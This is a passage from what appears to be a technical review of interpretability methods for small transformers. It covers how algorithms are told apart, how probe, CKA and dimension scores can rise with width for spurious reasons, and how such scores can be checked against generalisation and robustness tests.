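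The circle-isolation results are even harder to explain with a single account. If both original models used only midpoints, removing all but one circle should have damaged both at the same differences, but only the Pizza model was damaged in this way. Both findings can be true because the new work compares the geometry of neurons before the feed-forward layer's non-linearity, while the intervention tests the whole path from input to answer.

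On balance, the evidence supports a shared strategy in which several circles each narrow down the answer, with varying amounts of multiplication from attention. The sharp boundary between two algorithms may then be a gradual change that the scores make look abrupt. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which additions fail when part of the network is damaged also requires knowing how much multiplication comes from attention.

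### Training data can change the algorithm and the size needed

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest transformers that can learn the operations in ListOps, a dataset of nested calculations on lists of numbers. For example, in MAX(2, SUM(4, 9), 1), with addition modulo 10, the inner sum is 3, so the answer is the maximum of 2, 3 and 1, which is 3. The models were recurrent transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, and a model counted as having learned a task once it reached 80% accuracy.

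Modular addition was the hardest operation to learn alone. When the training data also included compatible operations, such as taking the maximum and the median, models learned addition with two to seven times fewer parameters. Other pairings did not help. The size of the smallest model that can learn addition therefore depends partly on which other operations are in the training data.

The mixture also seems to have changed what the models learned. The embeddings of models trained on addition alone showed little numerical structure, which suggests that these models had memorised the addition table. Models trained on the mixture arranged the numbers more systematically and separated odd numbers from even ones. They also relied more on attention and less on the feed-forward layers.

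A control experiment used a shuffled addition table, which removes the arithmetic pattern but leaves a table to memorise. When this table replaced ordinary addition in the training mixture, accuracy on it stayed below 80%, so the benefit of mixing probably depends on number structure that the operations share. In another experiment, models trained first on the easier operations then learned addition at sizes where training from scratch had failed. Models of those sizes could therefore hold a solution, but training on addition alone had not found it.

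This is weaker evidence about mechanism than circle isolation. Ordered embeddings do not prove that a model uses the order to calculate, as the unused quotient in the digit-extraction models showed. A threshold of 80% also includes models that still make many mistakes, so some of the internal differences may exist because the models have learned the task to different degrees.

### A flat curve at 61% or 93%

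Accuracy can also level off below 100% because models of every size learn the same incomplete rule. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. In base 30, a one-layer model of width 32 with under 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% accuracy, and a 24-layer model of width 1,024 with 714 million parameters reached 93.4%. In base 31, models of all sizes stayed at about 61%.

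The errors followed a pattern. A model learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one on its list that divided both inputs. In base 10, the list contained 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not 3, so the model answered 4 for a pair whose greatest common divisor was 12. It made the same prediction for almost all pairs with the same correct answer.

The models learned the divisors that can be recognized from a number's last digits. In base 10, the final digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the final two digits show whether it is divisible by 4. In base 30, the final digit shows whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. In base 31, the final digit shows only whether it is divisible by 31.

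This rule determines the accuracy almost exactly. Two random whole numbers have greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is about 61% for k = 1, 15% for k = 2 and 7% for k = 3. The following ceilings are the sums of these probabilities over the answers that a base-30 model gets right.

| Answers that the model gets right in base 30 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 60.8% |
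| Products of one number each from {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5} | 93.2% |
| The same with 8, 27 and 25 added to the respective sets | 94.6% |
| Every number whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5 | 95.0% |

The smallest and largest models both scored close to 93.2%, which suggests they had learned the same short list. With longer training, the best base-30 model in the main experiments reached 94.7%, which is consistent with learning the longer list. In base 31, the 61% is roughly what a program would score by always answering 1.

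The short list covers only 17 of the possible answers from 1 to 100, so 93% accuracy doesn't mean that the model had nearly solved the task. Large common divisors are rare, so going from 17 correct answers to 27 raises accuracy on the ordinary test set by less than two percentage points. Charton also used a test set in which all 100 answers were equally common, which makes the missing answers easier to see.

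The models also had enough capacity to do better. The original training data, in which nearly all pairs contained large numbers, had kept models of every size on the same plateau. Charton changed the sampling so that numbers with few digits appeared as often as numbers with many, and kept the same test. A four-layer model of width 512 then reached 98.2% accuracy in base 30 and 97.2% in base 31, getting 56 and 44 of the 100 possible answers right.

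Some plateaus also ended without any change in the data. In base 1000, one model's loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs before the model learned to recognise a common divisor of 3. Its accuracy on pairs with that divisor rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs.

Charton was able to find the rule from inputs and outputs alone because the models made systematic mistakes. The rule describes which answers the models produce but not how they calculate them, and two networks with different internal methods could follow the same rule. A model with perfect accuracy makes no mistakes to learn from, so the evidence has to come from its logits and from interventions.

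### A procedure for telling algorithms apart

The length-6 sorting agents, which might use either a single scale or 15 separate comparisons, can serve as an example.

1. List the candidate algorithms before measuring anything, including memorisation and mixtures of the others. If possible, build a small model of each by hand and run every planned score on it. This shows which values to expect and whether the score can separate the candidates at all.

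2. Derive a prediction on which the candidates disagree. On a single scale, the gap between 6 and 1 equals the gap between 6 and 3 plus the gap between 3 and 1. Separate comparisons do not have to add up like this. Sometimes the prediction concerns size, as with relation-based and inventory-based counting, which need different numbers of hidden units.

3. Test it on the logits of correct answers. For the sorting agent, compare how strongly it prefers to swap 6 and 1, 6 and 3, and 3 and 1 at the same two positions, averaged over the arrangements of the other numbers. Fit all the candidate formulas to the same logits and use inputs that played no part in choosing the formulas. If checkpoints are available, progress measures can show whether an earlier algorithm gave way to a later one.

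4. Change the quantity that a candidate algorithm uses. If the agent has a single scale, moving 3 along it to a point between 4 and 5 should reverse the comparison of 3 with 4 and leave the other comparisons of 3 unchanged. A random change of the same size provides a control. If both changes do similar damage, the result says little about the scale.

5. Repeat the tests over several seeds at each width, and report how many models fit each algorithm and how many fit none. An average score can hide a split between two types, just as average accuracy can. Even if ten seeds all use the same algorithm, another could still appear in up to about a quarter of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

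## Measuring representations across widths without false signals

If an internal score rises with width while accuracy stays flat, the rise may come from how the score is calculated rather than from better representations. Many scores rise with width even when the vectors are random, because longer vectors give a fitting procedure more features to use. An experimenter therefore needs to know what each score would be at each width if the model had learned nothing.

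### Probes

A good probe score shows that a model's internal vectors contain enough information to recover some quantity, such as the number of inversions in a list.

A linear classifier in d dimensions has d weights and a bias, which is enough to fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position, meaning points without special alignments. For example, a straight line can split three points on a plane into any two groups, unless all three lie on one line. A linear probe on a model of width 128 can therefore fit any labels on 100 examples, even random ones. At width 16, it can fit only about two in a trillion of the possible labellings of 100 examples.

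Regression probes have the same problem. If the target is pure noise, a least-squares fit to n examples at width d explains on average d/(n − 1) of the variation in its training data. With 100 examples, that is 16% at width 16, 65% at width 64 and 100% from width 99 upwards. On a graph, this would look like a representation that improves with width and then levels off.

Scoring the probe on held-out examples removes this false signal, because a fit to noise does not carry over to new data. But with a fixed number of training examples, held-out scores can be biased against wide models. For normally distributed vectors and 200 training examples, the held-out squared error of a least-squares probe is about 9% above the unavoidable noise at width 16 and 184% above it at width 128. Adding training examples or penalizing large weights reduces this gap.

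Held-out examples can't be used to detect an overfit probe if they contain the same tokens as the training examples. Suppose a probe tries to recover the values 1 to 6 from the six token embeddings of a sorting model. From width 5 upwards, a linear regression can fit any six numbers to six vectors in general position, so it would fit scrambled values as perfectly as the correct ones. The held-out score would also be perfect, because every held-out list contains the same six tokens.

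In a better test, the experimenter holds out a whole token, fits the probe to the other five and predicts the held-out token's value. The experimenter can repeat this for each token, add up the errors and compare the total with the total for every other way of assigning the values 1 to 6 to the tokens. If the true order and its reverse have the smallest error of all 720 assignments, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

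### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has the same randomly chosen tag wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

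| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task but differed greatly in their capacity to memorise. Weight decay and smaller training sets also improved selectivity in some cases. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve it.

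Control tasks can also change a comparison between representations. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to identify. Extra width could have the same effect by reducing the overlap between token vectors, which makes tokens easier to tell apart.

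Selectivity can be uninformative on toy tasks. In the six-token example, it is zero at every width from 5 upwards, even for a model that places its tokens on a perfect scale. At those widths, we cannot use the probe to tell whether a model has a scale.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unnatural and that the best model for it is one that only memorises. For example, "love" would always have the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This score reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn, and the paper reports that it needs less probe tuning.

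A control should preserve whatever shortcut the experimenter suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes classified hidden states by whether they restored a language model's answer. States from early in the chain of reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat it, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Probes of sorting models need a similar control, because these models' vectors mix a token's value with its position.

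### An untrained model of the same width

Another baseline comes from fitting the same probe to a random-weight model of the same width. The widths must match because a wider random network can support more computation.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) measured how well two-layer transformers perform when their attention and feed-forward layers are frozen at their random starting values. They trained only the token vectors, the position vectors and the output layer. The table gives median test accuracy over ten seeds.

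| Task | Frozen interior, width 16 | Frozen interior, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 100% |
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 87.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

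At width 1,024, the random layers already contained a usable computation for these tasks, and the trained vectors only had to direct inputs into it. Perfect accuracy at that width therefore does not show that training organised the internal layers. In the bracket task, the fully trained wide model did worse than the fully trained narrow one.

The frozen models also had some of the geometry that researchers look for in trained ones. In modular addition, their number embeddings formed circles. Zhong and Andreas describe the solution as similar to the Clock because its distance irrelevance was 0.88. But its gradient symmetricity, also 0.88, is closer to the Pizza's, so the two scores indicate different algorithms.

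A probe on an untrained model gives a lower baseline than these frozen models do. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy was 0.4% on held-out modular additions and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. An experimenter should therefore use both baselines: the fully random model to measure what a probe can extract from random vectors, and the frozen model to measure what trained embeddings can achieve when the intermediate layers aren't trained.

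Transformers with frozen random interiors are less useful for tasks that need many dimensions. In a memorisation test at width 128, frozen models recalled 4.5% of the facts, while fully trained models recalled 80.5%. When frozen models had to imitate small random transformers, their error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32. Zhong and Andreas conclude that freezing the interior works best when a task needs only a low-dimensional subspace, as many toy tasks do.

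### Projecting to a common dimension

The experimenter can also give every probe the same number of inputs, for instance by reducing a width-128 model's vectors to 16 coordinates before fitting the probe, to match a width-16 model. The reduction must not use the labels, because it could then select the 16 directions that happen to fit them best, which would restore the wider model's advantage.

Two common ways to choose the coordinates are principal components and random projection. Principal components keep the directions in which the vectors vary most, so they can discard a direction that the model uses but that varies little. A random projection does not favour large variation, but it reduces 128 directions to 16 and can mix quantities that were separate. Averaging over several random projections makes the result depend less on which projection is drawn. If the wide model still scores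 higher with both methods, the size of the probe does not explain its advantage. A lower score may only mean that the wide model spreads the information over more coordinates.

Limiting the rank of a linear probe, which is the number of independent directions it uses, is not a substitute. A probe for a single number or a yes-or-no label uses only one direction at any width, but it can still choose that direction from all 128 dimensions.

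### Similarity between models

Similarity indices compare two models' internal vectors on the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. The calculation starts by subtracting the average vector from each model's vectors. It then takes the dot product of the vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives one table of dot products per model. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

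CKA = ‖Y<sup>T</sup>X‖² / (‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖)

Here X and Y hold the centred vectors, with one row per input, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA can compare models of different widths, and it doesn't change if a model's vectors are rotated or all multiplied by the same nonzero number. A value of 1 means that both models have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, though they may use those similarities differently.

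Some older indices, such as canonical correlation analysis, give the same value after any invertible linear transformation of a representation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such an index cannot distinguish representations whose vectors span as many dimensions as there are examples. With 100 examples, it is therefore useless at width 128.

CKA still works at that width, but its chance level rises. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA between unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples. For random vectors with uncorrelated coordinates, a fuller calculation gives an expected CKA of about d/(n + d).

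| Width | Chance CKA with 100 examples | Chance CKA with 720 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 128 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The second column matters for sorting models because lists of six items have only 720 possible orders and an experimenter cannot collect more. Real vectors vary mostly in a few directions, so their chance level is usually lower than in the table.

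Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly by shuffling one model's rows, so that each input's vector in one model is paired with another input's vector in the other. They repeat this about 200 times, calculate CKA each time and take a threshold t near the 95th percentile. Scores below t become 0, and a higher score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t). A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.53 if t is 0.15, but only 0.07 if t is 0.57.

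This correction weakened the well-known finding that language and vision models become more alike as they grow more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with captions. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. That score's chance level does not depend on width, because it is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of samples.

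Part of the original trend came from searching across layers. Researchers often report the most similar pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. The shuffled comparison has to repeat this search, or the reported maximum will still be too high. A width sweep that also adds layers has this problem as well as the one caused by width.

### Agreement across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations when trained from different seeds. They used raw CKA, so one would need to check the chance level before attributing the trend to learning.

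Even a shuffled baseline is not enough, because the models receive the same inputs. Suppose the inputs vary equally in 12 independent directions, and each of two networks is a random matrix that maps them to d dimensions. With many examples, the expected CKA between the two networks is about d/(d + 13). This is 0.55 at width 16 and 0.91 at width 128, although neither network has learned anything. CKA rises with width because wider random maps preserve the similarities between inputs more accurately.

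This agreement is real, but it comes from the inputs rather than from training. Shuffling destroys it, so it would still raise the calibrated score. The experimenter should therefore also measure agreement between untrained models of each width, and check whether training raises it more in wide models than in narrow ones.

### Effective dimension

The usual measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares:

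(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 4, 4, 1 and 1, it is 100/34, or about 2.9. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, but neither a high nor a low value is better in itself.

Small samples bias the ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the uncorrected estimate:

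1/estimate ≈ 1/examples + 1/neurons + 1/true value

The "true value" is the limit of the estimate as the numbers of examples and neurons go to infinity. If the true value is 50 and there are 100 examples, the estimate is about 11 at width 16, 26 at width 128 and 32 at width 1,024. Chun and colleagues provide corrections for the number of examples, the number of neurons or both.

Comparisons between transformers usually need only the correction for examples. Correcting for neurons makes sense in brain recordings, where the measured neurons are a sample from a much larger population. In a transformer of width 16, the experimenter sees all 16 coordinates and the vectors cannot spread over more than 16 directions, so correcting for neurons would estimate the dimension of a wider network that doesn't exist.

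Noise can cause a larger error. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines token vectors averaged over a limited number of contexts. Each token's average contains some noise, spread roughly evenly over all d dimensions. Suppose a model has three real directions with a variance of 1 each, and the noise adds 0.02 to the variance in every dimension. The participation ratio is then 3.5 at width 16, 9.7 at width 128 and 156 at width 1,024.

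The size of this error also differs between models. The variance that causes it differed by a factor of 700 across the seeds in *Through the Looking Glass*, and it tended to be larger in better models, whose token vectors depend more on context. The paper therefore splits the contexts into two halves and measures only the variation they share, because independent errors in the two halves cancel on average.

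### Scores against a hypothesised structure

Some scores measure how well a model matches a specific hypothesis, as the non-inversion share does for ordered attention. With random weights, that score averages 50% at every width. Other scores, however, depend on a search, and wide models have more places to search.

Suppose an experimenter looks for a single coordinate that puts six token embeddings in numerical order, either rising or falling. A random coordinate does so with probability 2/720. The chance of finding at least one such coordinate is about 4% at width 16, 30% at width 128 and 94% at width 1,024. To correct for this, the experimenter can repeat the whole search with the token values shuffled, or choose the coordinate on one set of inputs and score it on another. The second method only works if the two sets contain different tokens.

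Low overlap between embeddings can also be a false signal, because random vectors overlap less as width grows. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared token embeddings across dozens of language models. In many, the overlaps after training were distributed much like those of random vectors, except for a longer tail of related tokens such as "cat" and "cats".

Guha estimates a model's overlap tolerance as the average overlap plus two standard deviations. Random vectors of width d would give about 2/√d, or 0.07 at width 768 and 0.03 at width 4,096. Larger models tended to have lower values, but Guha leaves open whether this reflects a useful trade-off or just their scale. A fairer score divides the measured overlap by its value in an untrained model of the same width.

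### Belief states, a case with a known target

For a few tasks, we can derive mathematically what an ideal representation should contain. One such task uses mess3, a random process with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the symbol that matches the resulting state 85% of the time, and each of the other symbols 7.5% of the time.

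An ideal observer sees only the symbols and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. Before the first symbol, each state has a probability of one third. After an A, the probabilities are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, they change to about 36%, 59% and 5%. After B B, the second state has a probability of 97% rather than about 59%, so a model that uses only the last symbol cannot compute the right belief. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal that a computer can calculate exactly.

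Shai and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict the next symbol encode these beliefs in their final layer, where a linear probe can recover them. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) followed this encoding through much longer training. He trained 16 transformers of about 142,000 parameters from different seeds for 10 million steps. At regular intervals, he fitted a probe to predict the ideal beliefs and measured its squared error on 1,024 held-out sequences.

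The probe's error fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps, and the prediction loss fell similarly. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe error reached a minimum, rose and then seemed to level off.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging close to the ideal beliefs but not exactly to them, because a transformer of finite size cannot calculate them exactly. For example, if one coordinate starts at 1 and settles at −0.1, while its ideal value is 0, its squared error falls from 1 to 0 as it passes the ideal value, then rises to 0.01 and stays there. The score could therefore get worse as the network approaches the best solution available to it. This simple model explains the shape of the curve, but a fitted version did not match the measurements closely.

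All these runs used the same architecture, so they show the effect of training length, not width. Farrugia-Roberts leaves width for future work and describes the link between representation and prediction as a correlation. A width sweep on this task would be valuable because the target does not come from the widest model. It would still need an untrained baseline at each width and models at matched stages of training.

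### Structure that is present but unused

Probes and similarity indices describe what a model's vectors contain, but only a causal intervention can show what the model uses.

An informal forum experiment tested a transformer on a task related to mess3. The process included a random coin flip that affected the hidden states for a while and then became irrelevant. The experimenter expected the transformer to discard the result at that point, but a probe could still recover it long afterwards. Removing the direction that encoded the result did not affect predictions at that stage, but removing it earlier, when the flip still mattered, sharply raised the loss.

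Narrowing the model did not remove the unused information either, probably because attention could read the coin again from the earlier symbols, so the model did not need to store it. When the task had many coins, narrower models did lose some of the results, starting with the oldest. The post gives few numbers and has not been peer-reviewed. If the pattern holds, a probe score could rise with width because wider models keep more unused information.

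Greater width can also affect intervention results, because it weakens the usual control, a random change of the same size. If a model uses only three directions, as Schiffman's models did, a random change puts on average 3/16, or 19%, of its squared length into those directions at width 16, but only 2% at width 128. The random change therefore does less damage in the wide model, which makes the targeted change look more special by comparison. A better control swaps in values from other real inputs. Removing one direction may also have no effect because another carries the same information, so the experimenter should check whether a new probe can still recover the quantity.

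Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared the number of features present in a language model with the number that affect its output. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent each hidden vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They applied seven dictionaries of different sizes to the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Width in this experiment means the number of dictionary entries, while the model's own width stayed at 2,304.

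| | Smallest dictionary | Largest dictionary | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the dictionary | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Features counted as represented | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Features counted as causal | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

A feature counted as represented if it was active more than once in 10,000 tokens, and as causal if its estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold. Causal features made up 2.1% of the represented features in the smallest dictionary and 0.6% in the largest, so most of the features that the larger dictionaries added had little measured effect on the output.

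These figures depend on several choices, including the threshold for counting a dictionary entry as causal. Sarkar and Deka set it so that the top 2% of entries in the smallest dictionary would qualify, which fixes the starting number at 328. With a threshold ten times lower, the number of causal features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of represented features, and the result failed a robustness test that they had specified in advance. An appendix reports only 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth over another range of thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth in the main text at 0.3 times the original threshold.

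The count also depends on how the dictionary activates its entries. Replacing the part that selects active entries with a random one raised the causal count from 328 to 3,040. In a test with known causal directions, the dictionaries recovered none of them. The count therefore measures how many entries affect the output, and several entries can describe the same direction in the model.

The model never changed, so its representation cannot have become richer as the dictionary grew. The larger dictionary divided the same vectors into more features. An experimenter who trains larger dictionaries for wider transformers could mistake the extra features for an effect of width. Using one dictionary size for all models helps, as does reporting causal features separately from represented ones at several thresholds.

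| Measure | How width alone can affect it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | The probe has more numbers to adjust and can memorise tokens more easily | Held-out examples and tokens, control tasks, untrained models, a common dimension |
| CKA | The chance level rises with d/n | Shuffle the pairing of inputs |
| Agreement across seeds | Wide random maps preserve the similarities between inputs | Compare pairs of untrained models |
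| Participation ratio | Noise spreads over more dimensions | Correct for the number of examples and compare split halves |
| Structure found by searching | There are more coordinates to search | Repeat the search with shuffled values |
| Overlap | Random vectors overlap less | Divide by the overlap in an untrained model |
| Causal intervention | Random changes miss the directions in use more often | Swap in values from other real inputs |

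## Testing whether a better representation makes a better model

An internal score can pass every check for false signals and still measure something that has no effect on what the model does. In practice, the score is useful only if it predicts something that accuracy does not, such as how well the model handles longer inputs or how easily it learns a related task.

### Tests beyond the original task

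Longer inputs can show whether a model learned a general rule or one that works only at the lengths used in training, but the test is fair only if the model can accept both lengths from the start. Bhalla and colleagues' agents for lists of six have no learned vector for a seventh number or position, and no output for a sixth swap, so they would fail on lists of eight however well they represented order.

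An ordinary test set contains few rare inputs, such as additions with long carries, so it can miss the errors a model makes on them. The experimenter should choose these inputs before comparing models of different widths, keep some out of training, and score them separately.

*Noise* tests measure how large a disturbance it takes to change a model's answers. If an agent already sorts every possible list, scrambling its input only produces another list it can sort, so the noise has to go into its internal vectors. The result depends on how the experimenter scales the noise. Noise of a fixed total length has the same flaw as the random changes used as controls for interventions, because less of it falls along the directions a wide model uses. A model of width 128 would look almost three times as robust as one of width 16, even if it were just the narrow model rotated into 128 coordinates. Adding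 noise of equal size to every coordinate avoids this problem but makes models with longer vectors look more robust, so experimenters should also report the vector lengths.

*Pruning* removes the smallest weights to see how many a model needs. Removing 90% of a square weight matrix leaves about 26 weights at width 16 and 1,638 at width 128. The pruned wide matrix still has about six times as many weights as the full narrow one. Experimenters should therefore compare models with the same number of weights remaining, as well as models with the same percentage removed.

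*Lower precision* tests whether margins survive rounding. A margin of 0.5 is safe as long as rounding changes each logit by less than 0.25. The experimenter can reduce every model from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and record the lowest precision at which each makes no errors. The hand-coded addition models that use 64-bit numbers would probably fail at the first reduction, a weakness that can't be detected from their accuracy alone.

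Reusing a model on a new task tests whether its internal vectors contain information that the original task did not require. The usual method freezes every layer except the last and trains a new last layer. A wider model gives that layer more inputs, so this test needs the same controls as a probe, including an untrained network of the same width.

All these comparisons need several seeds, a learning rate chosen for each width, and models with equal accuracy on the original task.

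### Wide image networks on a second task

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) reported an early result in favour of width in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*. They trained image networks to recognise the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and varied the number of neurons in the second-to-last layer. Networks with 20 and 2,048 neurons reached the same test accuracy, 99.0%, but only the wider network's vectors separated different ways of writing a digit, such as 7s with and without a crossing line.

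To test whether such detail is useful, they shifted the digits sideways and trained fully connected networks to predict the size of the shift, which had 28 possible values. They then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one to name the digit. Accuracy on the shift task was nearly the same at all widths, but on the digit task it rose sharply with width.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari kept the number of parameters roughly equal across the networks in this experiment by making the narrow ones deeper. The widest had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, and the narrowest had 20 layers of 250. Parameter count therefore does not explain the result, but depth might. In the narrowest network, information about the digit had to pass through 20 layers that had learned only to find the shift, and each layer could lose some of that information.

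Gilboa and Gur-Ari also caution that narrow layers act as a bottleneck. The images have 784 pixels, and accuracy on the digit task rose quickly until the width reached 784, then more slowly. At that width it only equalled the accuracy of a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels, so the features of narrower networks were less useful for the new task than the original image. The gain above 784 is better evidence of useful features, but some of it might not require training, because a wide layer with random weights also gives a linear classifier more features to use, as in Zhong and Andreas's frozen transformers.

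A second experiment, on photographs, varied the width of the second-to-last layer without making the narrow networks deeper. The networks first learned to tell aquatic mammals, fish and flowers apart, and a new last layer then learned 15 finer classes, such as beaver and dolphin. Widening the layer again hardly changed accuracy on the first task but raised it on the second.

In both experiments, the wide networks kept information that the second task needed but the first did not. This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that they represented the first task better. They might have no advantage on a new task that needs only the information the first task needed.

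### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Models with equal accuracy can fail on different inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared 100 image networks that had 62 layers with 100 that had 14 layers and twice the width. The two groups' average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, but their accuracy on individual images differed much more than it did between two groups of the same design.

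On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, wide and deep networks had statistically significant differences in accuracy on 419 of 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The differences were small. On structures and geological formations, wide networks scored 74.9% and deep networks 74.6%. On consumer goods, deep networks scored 72.4% and wide networks 72.1%.

This comparison is between wide and deep networks, so it does not show how a wide network's mistakes differ from a narrow network's when both have the same depth and accuracy. It does show that networks with the same average accuracy can make consistently different mistakes. For toy models that make no mistakes, an experimenter can instead record which inputs they get wrong first as noise increases or precision falls.

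Nguyen and colleagues also found that when networks were very wide or deep for the amount of training data, many of their later layers had almost the same representation. Deleting some of those layers barely reduced accuracy. A wide model may therefore keep its accuracy after pruning because it contains redundant parts, not because its representation is better organised.

### A majority vote at widths from 1 to 1,024

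The narrowest models did best in a test on longer inputs. In the self-published study *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, Elimadi (2026) trained one-layer transformers to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. The models have one attention head, no position vectors and no feed-forward layer. They average the attention output over all positions and pass the result to a linear classifier.

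At width 1, each token's vector is a single number, and two scores describe all of the model's attention. A 0 gives the score s<sub>same</sub> to another 0 and s<sub>diff</sub> to a 1. In the ten models trained on strings of odd length, these scores were about 0.55 and −0.55. When the scores are equal and opposite, 1s behave in the same way as 0s. After softmax, the difference of 1.1 means that each position gives about three times as much weight to a token that matches its own as to one that does not.

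In a string of 11 digits with six 1s, positions that hold a 1 put 78% of their attention on 1s, and positions that hold a 0 put 29% on 1s. The average over all positions is 55.7%, slightly above the true share of 54.5%. This average depends only on the share of 1s, not on the string's length, and is exactly 50% for a tie. A classifier with its threshold at 50% is therefore correct at any length, apart from rounding errors.

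A known theoretical solution is simpler still. Both scores are zero, so every position attends equally to all the others, and the model calculates the share of 1s directly. None of the ten models came close to this solution. They would all have scored poorly on a measure of similarity to it, although they passed the test on longer strings.

Elimadi trained models on strings of length 11 and tested them on strings of length 301, with ten seeds at each width.

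| Width | Accuracy at length 301 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% for every seed |
| 112 | average of about 97.6% |
| 512 | average of about 88.3%, with three seeds near chance |
| 1,024 | average of about 73.5%, with six failed seeds |

Accuracy was perfect at widths up to 52. The figures at width 1,024 are consistent with each other, because if four seeds scored 100%, the other six averaged about 56%, which is close to guessing. The test is hard, since about 9% of random strings of length 301 have a majority of only one.

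In a separate experiment from the study, models trained on strings of odd length averaged only 95.5% at length 100, which looks inconsistent with the perfect scores. Ties, which occur only at even lengths, may explain this. About 8% of random strings of length 100 are ties, which the study counts as 0. A model that answers 1 for ties would score about 92% even if it made no other mistakes.

Ties also affected training. When more than a fifth of the training strings were ties, average accuracy at length 100 fell to 70.9%. Removing the ties raised it to 95.8%.

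The failures at large widths may come from the training settings. The study reports a single learning rate of 0.01 for all its experiments. It used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately, for the width comparison, although its summary of the width-1 result names Adam. Both optimisers change each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, even if the gradient is small. If those changes all push a sum over 1,024 coordinates in the same direction, one step can move the sum about a thousand times as far as a single coordinate. A lower learning rate might therefore prevent the failures.

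The width comparison also covers only length 301, so the failed models may not have learned the task even at length 11. The study is therefore weak evidence that width harms generalisation, but better evidence that one dimension can be enough for a solution that works at 27 times the training length.

### Taxi routes and detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a game in which a program can reach high accuracy without tracking the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and any column that is not full is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of board positions.

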